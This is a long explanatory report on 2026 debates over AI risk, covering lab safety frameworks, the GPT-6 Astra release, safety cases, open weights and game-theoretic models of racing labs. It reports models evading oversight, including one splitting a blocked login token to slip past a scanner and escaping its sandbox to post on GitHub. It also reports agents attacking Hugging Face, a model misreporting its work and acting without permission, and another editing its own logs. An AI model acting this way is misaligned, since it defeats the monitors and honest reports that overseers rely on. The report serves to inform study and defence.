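Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender reject the fear on other grounds. They argue that stories about future machine minds help the companies by making their products look more powerful than they are and drawing attention away from what people do with them. Bender and Gebru co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. In their view, asking what an AI wants is a mistake, and the useful questions are who built it, whose work the builders used and who gets hurt.

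They can point to real harms that did not require an intelligent machine. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a suspect. A contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them.

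The claim that worrying about existential risk makes people worry less about immediate harms has less support. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. The researchers who responded to AI Impacts' survey also worried about both. Legislators may behave differently, because they have limited time and lobbyists compete for it.

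Events in 2026 also weakened the argument that people are responsible for all of AI's dangers. OpenAI's negligence before the July attack fits Gebru and Bender's emphasis on responsibility. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and its servers would have been no safer if the agents understood nothing they wrote. The two camps now agree more about the danger of concentrated power, which was among the concerns that researchers raised most often in the 2025 interviews about automated AI research.

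### Inside the labs

The September resignations prompted more people to say they share Jacob Coxon's fear. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace "frankly terrifying" and said no single company or country could solve the problem. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These people chose to speak, and nobody has published a survey of the staff at any frontier lab.

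On 25 November 2026 Axios cited unnamed sources who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees close to Dario Amodei that people will, and should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and adds that Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any transfer of control over society, and that Sam Altman called earlier that month for people to keep authority over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the Axios account, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

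Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He also said the Axios article confused government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

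Amodei did see dangers in automating tasks. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he said Anthropic does not expect Claude to build one frontier model after another safely without meaningful human supervision. He warned against relying too heavily on safety research done by AI, and suggested slowing some deployments to give workers time to adapt. He also dismissed his rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they too keep releasing products that automate more work.

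Amodei's denial is convincing about his own views, because he has argued for democratic control of AI in several published essays. But it can't show what his employees think, which was the subject of Axios's report. Axios's sources can't show what Anthropic's staff as a whole think either, because they described only some of the staff, and rival executives have an interest in the story.

His distinction between tasks and government also leaves out many decisions that fall in between. Settling an insurance claim, choosing whom to hire and deciding which patient to treat first are all tasks, but each gives whoever does it some power over other people. Amodei wants governments, companies and individuals to decide case by case how much of this work to automate, but the researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment fear exactly that process.

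## How do the two sides decide when a system is safe enough to use?

A company that has trained a model has to decide whether to use it before researchers agree on the chance of a catastrophe. Under iterative deployment, the company gives the model to a few users early, watches what goes wrong, fixes the problems and widens access. Under the precautionary rule, it holds the model back until it has good evidence that the model is safe. People who want to build fast tend to prefer iterative deployment, and people who fear losing control tend to prefer precaution, but a lab can apply both to the same model.

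### Learning from use or waiting for evidence

The main argument for iterative deployment is that real work exposes problems that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which misbehaved in ways the usual tests had not covered when some of the company's staff used it. On one task it tried to fetch other systems' private solutions. When a scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

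Defenders also say society needs time to adapt. Schools and security teams can adjust to a slightly better model every few months, but they would struggle if labs held back years of improvements and released them all at once.

On the precautionary side, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants them to pass technical tests before release, and governments to have the power to block or reverse a release that endangers the public. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argues that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants labs to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop a single human error from becoming a disaster.

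Supporters of iterative deployment assume that early failures will be small, visible and repairable. If an insurer's model underpays one claim in 1,000 and the firm notices after 10,000 claims, it has to repay about ten customers and has learned about the fault. Supporters of the precautionary rule assume that some failures are too big to learn from. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $200 billion loss has an expected cost of $200 million, so a delay that halved the chance would be worth up to $100 million. But nobody knows the real chance, and the two sides would estimate it very differently.

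They also disagree about who should bear the risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, quotes a post by Sean Heelan, who wrote that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan argued that people instead expect a lab to train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with anyone else. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if OpenAI could pay for the damage and did, but not if the damage might be unlimited. That is a sensible line, but someone still has to judge beforehand whether a model could do unlimited damage.

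Even a harmless mistake can be impossible to undo. OpenAI's long-running model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been instructed to post results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then published its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published instructions for making a weapon.

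Supporters of precaution add that it has to begin before customers get a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts using a system for certain real-world tasks as deployment, which would include a lab's engineers using a model to write code. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI made its case for iterative deployment, its staff traced the Hugging Face attack to agents still in testing.

OpenAI has since started its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system.

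### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. Twenty companies have promised to publish one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had done so.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by naming the dangers the company will track. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition reserves the strictest treatment for harm that leaves no time to learn from mistakes. Slower dangers, such as an economy coming to depend on AI, don't meet the requirement to be measurable because no test of a single model would detect them.

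OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each danger.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
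| Self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Does research better than any human scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is well short of the fivefold threshold in the last row, although the two measures use different starting points.

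OpenAI then tests the model with methods designed to bring out everything it can do. A model that reaches High in biology or hacking needs strong safeguards before customers get it. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to accept the safeguards as good enough, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders can advise, but only people who work for OpenAI or sit on its board can refuse approval. The company publishes a summary of its tests.

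Other labs' frameworks differ in what sets off stronger measures. Because the labs revise them often, the table gives the date of each edition.

| Lab and edition | What the lab judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dangerous ability in three fields | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk, set out in Risk Reports | Publication, with provision for outside review |
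| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels", with alert thresholds set below them | Internal councils review and approve a response plan |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | No release at its high level; development stops at its critical level |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on chosen tests, such as answering fewer than one in 20 harmful requests | Release if the scores are within the limits |

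Anthropic's first policy resembled OpenAI's. It set capability levels with matching safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports and a roadmap for its safety work, and lists separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says in its change log that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which is a much weaker commitment than its earlier promise to pause.

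Google DeepMind leaves the decision to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). xAI's test scores are the easiest for an outsider to check, but they measure danger less well, because one useful answer about a pathogen could matter more than 19 refusals. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds are more relevant because they describe the harm itself, but a lab has a lot of room to argue about whether its model has reached them. Meta's threshold also depends on what attackers could do without the model, so the same model could fail the test one year and pass it the next.

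### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company came to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Without waiting for proof that the model was that capable, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

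The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 edition specified none, so OpenAI had to write the standard when it already had the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that by 18 August some Astra training and testing had met the new requirements and was continuing. Much of the other work was still waiting, and the largest planned training run was on hold. Continuing some work probably complied with the framework, since OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. But the company was both setting the standard and judging whether it had met it, while work on an expensive model was delayed.

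One of the new rules shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue an activity after an alarm. When a monitor raises a highest-priority alarm, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff looked into an alert about agents exchanging messages and let the run continue. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

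On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when someone opened a web file in a well-defended browser.

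OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In its tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and Astra may have identified some of them as tests. Astra also did not refuse every hacking request, so OpenAI adds filters, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and monitors that can stop a task.

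The company split the release. Most users would get Astra without its most advanced hacking abilities, which went first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company used iterative deployment for ordinary work and precaution for hacking. This approach relies on filters to tell the two apart, which is hard because a security engineer looking for a flaw to repair may make the same request as a criminal.

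False alarms therefore affect people who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue. If a firm's own software calls the model, the task stops, so an insurer's AI claims agent could sit idle all night before anyone noticed.

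Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model tended to behave, which the company's capability thresholds do not measure. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Mowshowitz, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

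### Safety cases before training

On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI proposed going further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Under a threshold, a lab looks for danger and acts if it finds any. A safety case requires more than a failure to find danger, because the lab has to argue that the system is safe before it goes ahead.

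OpenAI's version has to cover how the lab trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that, among other things, staff should clean up training tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. It also says the automated graders that score a model should not see its chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning.

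OpenAI's procedure borrows from industries that expect people to rationalize their decisions. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines") that after the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a new flaw that undermines the case, a prepared plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

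A planned outside review of OpenAI's safeguards gives an idea of what such an argument looks like. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. As Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo Research will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for undermining its developers.
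- Demanding tests do not make it try.
- It has not tried during internal use.
- If it did try, its reasoning would give it away.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and in the office is much less reassuring, and OpenAI has already admitted that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. A good safety case at least shows this kind of dependence, which a list of passed tests could obscure.

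OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be far better than current practice but doubts they would be enough for a much more intelligent system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he would count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Counting those attempts would take little effort and give a lab earlier warning.

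The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers models that customers use, but it covers internal use only where a model might get round human oversight. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November close part of this gap, if the company applies them as strictly to models its staff use as to those its customers use.

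### Open-weight models

Most of Astra's safeguards run on OpenAI's servers. If the company published the model's weights, the filters, account checks and monitors would not come with them. The model would still refuse some requests, but anyone with enough skill and computing power could retrain it to stop refusing.

In 2026 a US government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Mythos later returned on a limited basis, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Anthropic could comply because customers reached the models through its own systems. Nobody could have withdrawn open-weight models this way, because copies would have kept running wherever people had downloaded them.

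Supporters of open weights see some of the same facts as advantages. An insurer that runs a model on its own computers can keep customers' medical records there, and no supplier can raise the price, change the model or switch it off. Researchers can look inside the model and repeat one another's experiments without a lab's permission, as Neel Nanda did when he reproduced some of Anthropic's interpretability findings. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI can query the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

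People who favour rapid release also argue that a lab should compare its model with what attackers already have, because holding back an American model protects very little if attackers can already download an equally good one. Axios cited two evaluations from before Astra's release that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. Chinese open models had also taken several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. David Sacks made a similar argument about delayed releases in general, warning that restrictions would undermine America's position in the race with China.

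This argument is sound for a single release, but it works badly as a rule for everyone. If each lab may release anything only slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, the accepted level of danger keeps rising and no lab ever has a reason to hold a model back. Releasing too early is also harder to correct than waiting too long, because a lab can publish a model's weights later but can't take them back. This hardly matters for a model that only drafts letters to policyholders, and the benefits of openness easily outweigh the risk. The case for waiting is much stronger for a model that can break into well-defended computers by itself, at least until defenders have had time to use it to repair their systems.

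### What a firm can do with its own agents

A firm that buys an agent can't write a full safety case for it, because it knows too little about the model's training. But it can decide what the agent can access and do. Suppose the insurer lets an agent read claim files and pay claims of up to £500, while a person approves anything larger. The insurer logs every action, runs the agent on a machine that can't reach the payroll system, and makes sure someone on duty can switch it off.

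The labs have already found weak points in each of these protections. Permissions and approvals usually apply to one action at a time, so they can miss a forbidden result that an agent reaches through several harmless-looking steps, as OpenAI's model did with its divided token. An agent with a £500 payment limit could pay a £2,000 claim in four parts, so the insurer also needs a limit on the total paid for each claim.

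Human approval also becomes a weaker check as work speeds up, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. If the insurer's agent handled 1,000 claims a day and each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about ten full-time employees. Managers who bought the agent to save on staff will be tempted to check fewer claims or let people approve them without reading them.

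A log is useful only if the agent can't edit it. Mythos 5 altered earlier records when people questioned it during AISI's tests, and OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts in a form nobody can overwrite. Isolation fails when seemingly separate machines share a service, as happened with OpenAI's agents in July. An off switch helps little if the person on duty needs proof of a problem before pressing it, or if nobody at the firm can process claims by hand while the agent is off. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would suit an insurer, because a short interruption costs it much less than a night of wrong decisions.

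A firm that can't check everything its agents do can choose what to check by asking which mistakes it could correct. The insurer can recover most overpayments and apologise for a late letter, so it can let the agent handle payments and letters and check a sample afterwards. It should keep a person in charge of cancelling cover, because a monthly audit might not reveal a mistaken cancellation until after the customer's house has burned down.

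## Does competition weaken safeguards?

Safety work takes time that a lab's rivals can use to catch up. If OpenAI spends six weeks securing its test machines, Google can use those weeks to win OpenAI's customers. Competition might therefore push every lab to do less safety work than it would without rivals, even if everyone in charge would rather be careful. In 2026 labs weakened some of their safety promises, but they also stopped training and shelved a model without being ordered to.

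### Why careful people might race carelessly

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

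A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The quantity μ measures how much skill matters, and if it is large, cutting corners gains a team very little.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included, they all choose

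s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies each choose 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases, again with μ at 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
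| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages are huge because the model lets a team trade safety directly for speed, and real precautions often slow a team much less, so these aren't forecasts. The model is still interesting for which factors make disaster more likely. More teams and more enmity do, as one would expect, and so does knowing more about capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind can't be as careful as one who sees a wide gap. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, so a lead of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (e = 1) leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

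There are exceptions. With less enmity, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself, as the table shows. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Labs in 2026 know a good deal about one another's capabilities, from public leaderboards and now from the training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, but they know less about one another's precautions. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, the OpenAI chief executive wants shared safety standards because companies don't understand one another's development practices well enough. That may be a bad combination, since a lab can see how close its rival is but not whether the rival is being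 careful. The model doesn't cover what labs know about their rivals' precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Mergers would ease the competitive pressure, but they would also give the remaining teams more power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but it has found a real gap in the model, which accounts for disasters but not for what a successful winner does next.

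### A game with two labs

A smaller game shows how the size of the feared accident changes what a lab should do. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each of two labs. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both are careful or both skip safety work. If only one skips it, that lab has an 80% chance of winning. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing an accident, and a careless winner has a 20% chance. An accident reduces each lab's payoff by L, whichever lab caused it, and the winner still keeps its 100.

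Lab A can then expect:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B skips safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 50 − 0.02L | 20 − 0.164L |
| Lab A skips safety work | 80 − 0.164L | 50 − 0.2L |

(The 0.164 is the chance of an accident when one lab is careless: 80% of 20%, plus 20% of 2%.)

Against a careful rival, Lab A gains 30 by skipping safety work but adds 0.144L to its expected losses, so it benefits overall if L is below about 208. Against a careless rival, it gains the same 30 but adds only 0.036L, because the rival would probably have won and might well have caused an accident anyway. Skipping safety work then benefits Lab A overall if L is below about 833.

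If L is below 208, each lab skips safety work whatever the other does. When L is 100, both labs end up with 30, but each would get 48 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful won't solve it, because each lab does better by breaking the promise.

When L is between 208 and 833, each lab does best by matching the other. Mutual care and mutual carelessness are both stable, so a lab's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. When L is 300, being careful is better only if the lab puts the chance that its rival will be careful above 59%. When L is 500, that threshold falls to 22%. Above 833, a lab should be careful even if it is sure its rival won't be.

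People who agree on every probability in the game but disagree about L will therefore recommend very different policies. Someone who puts L at 100 will think that a lab that holds back alone is conceding the race, and that only an enforced rule could change anyone's behaviour. Someone who puts it at 500 will want inspections and shared standards, because two labs that trust each other have no reason to cheat. Someone who puts it at 1,000 will tell a lab to be careful now, whatever Google or China does.

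L also covers only what the lab loses, so it can be small even when an accident is terrible for everyone else. A column in The New Indian Express makes this point against two chief executives who argued that customers abandon misaligned agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which wasn't the customer, so no customer's choice would have made OpenAI bear the loss.

If only the lab that caused the accident has to pay, the game's two thresholds become 200 and about 313, because a careful lab no longer suffers for its rival's mistakes. A bill of 350 would then make care the best choice in every case, whereas a shared disaster has to cost each lab more than 833. But 350 is three and a half times what winning is worth. Google might be able to pay that out of its other businesses. A company whose main asset is its place in the race would go bankrupt first, and it could take that into account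 when deciding how careful to be.

### When one side is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar game between two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state either races to build superintelligence, accepting a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. (A state that pauses can still win, so "pause" here means something closer to "go slowly and carefully".) The model has four variables:

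- Δ is the frontrunner's lead.
- W, from 0 to 1, is how much better it is to win than to lose safely.
- C is the cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and who is better placed to build it.

The game has one of four outcomes, depending on their values. The thresholds below come from the preprint's formulas, assuming the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). In the last column, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

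| Outcome | What the states do | Even race | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The even race has the same three zones as the game between the labs, with boundaries at similar multiples of the prize. The boundaries move a lot when the assumptions change. If σ doubles to 0.2, both states pause once C passes 2.2, because neither can be confident that a sprint would win. If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser still gets some of the benefit, they pause once C passes 5.9.

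Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and the mathematics supports that. They argue less convincingly that governments are coming to see the risk as larger, which would bring a moratorium nearer. Their evidence includes the safety institutes that countries began founding in November 2023, but by 2025 Britain had renamed its institute and the United States was telling Europe to regulate less. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a moratorium.

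The New Indian Express columnist calls Dario Amodei's September essay a "Subversion document" because Amodei expects China to keep racing and wants export controls to hold it back. The columnist objects that a shortage of chips wouldn't make the laggard more willing to pause. That is true in the model, but a laggard that is further behind also wins less often. Doubling the lead in the table's last column cuts a racing laggard's chance of beating a paused leader from about 38% to 8%, so the laggard's choice matters much less.

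### People in an artificial race

All of these models assume that players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how 338 people behaved when they raced in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

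Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that cautious people would make fewer unsafe moves. Neither prediction came true. When they searched the results for other patterns, they found that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and that players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead.

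The effect of the opponent's last move held up in every version of the analysis. The effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions (p = 0.048) and not in the other (p = 0.113), so the data don't fully support the study's title. The players risked only their own winnings, while a lab also risks other people's safety. Still, people who match their rivals' moves behave much like the labs in the middle zone of the game.

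### Promises that changed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training any model that crossed a danger threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that an executive gave competition as one reason, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the game's terms, the change may be sensible for a company in the middle zone, but Anthropic's promise to be careful now depends on its rivals being careful too, whereas it used to apply in all circumstances.

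OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, avoid adding much to the overall danger and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

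In the same revision, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company planned to deal with such risks in other ways. This removed a safeguard, but there is less reason to blame competition for it, because a lab might honestly conclude that it can learn more about propaganda by watching how people use a model than by testing it beforehand.

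Frameworks have also become stricter in places. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September that older frameworks focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to how labs develop them. OpenAI now prepares safety cases before its most important reinforcement learning runs, which its 2025 framework did not require. Safeguards have therefore not steadily weakened on paper, since labs have added checks on their own training even as they have made fewer firm promises about what they will do if a rival pulls ahead.

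A written promise is an imperfect guide to what a company will do. Around the time of the February change, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. But Anthropic slowed down in November, though no regulator had told it to.

### The pauses of 2026

Six times in 2026, a lab held back training or a release without a government order. (That excludes the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government ordered.)

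| When | Lab | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to September | Meta | Release of its Muse model | Safety concerns; in August Meta disclosed that Muse had hacked another company during a test |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra was a dangerous hacker |
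| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two security incidents reported in late July |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model got past security controls and onto the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Bad behaviour in tests, and objections from researchers |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

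Most of these pauses followed something going wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August slowdown to a model's escape from its sandbox, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's summer pause as a response to its own incidents. A lab that stops after an accident may have learned that accidents are more likely than it thought, which changes what is in its own interest. Its decision to stop therefore doesn't necessarily show that it has overcome competitive pressure. If the July attack convinced a lab that a careless winner had a 40% chance of an accident, double the figure in the game, the thresholds would fall from 208 and 833 to about 99 and 395. A lab that put L at 150 would go from always skipping safety work to matching its rival.

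Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a lab can restrain itself. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the delay was proactive. Outsiders have only the company's word for that, and the delay came after a bad summer for the whole industry. But Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had strong reason to reassure investors about growth.

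### What restraint cost

Both companies say they made sacrifices to slow down. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that the engineers could secure its systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and that in November it was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, some of which it had presumably put off fixing.

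Six weeks is also a long time in AI development. Amodei points out that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and the typical stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, so six weeks there equals about twelve at the old pace. Anthropic plans to add a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on future models.

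Investors did not seem to mind the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any lab that slows down, but it is weak, since technology shares were volatile that month for many reasons. One day's trading also can't show whether Anthropic will fall behind its competitors, which would take months to appear.

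The delay affected future models more than current income. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays". But the company had continued to update Mythos and Fable in the preceding months, so customers had something new to buy. OpenAI similarly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but had GPT-6.2 Sol on the market by mid-November.

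### What rivals did meanwhile

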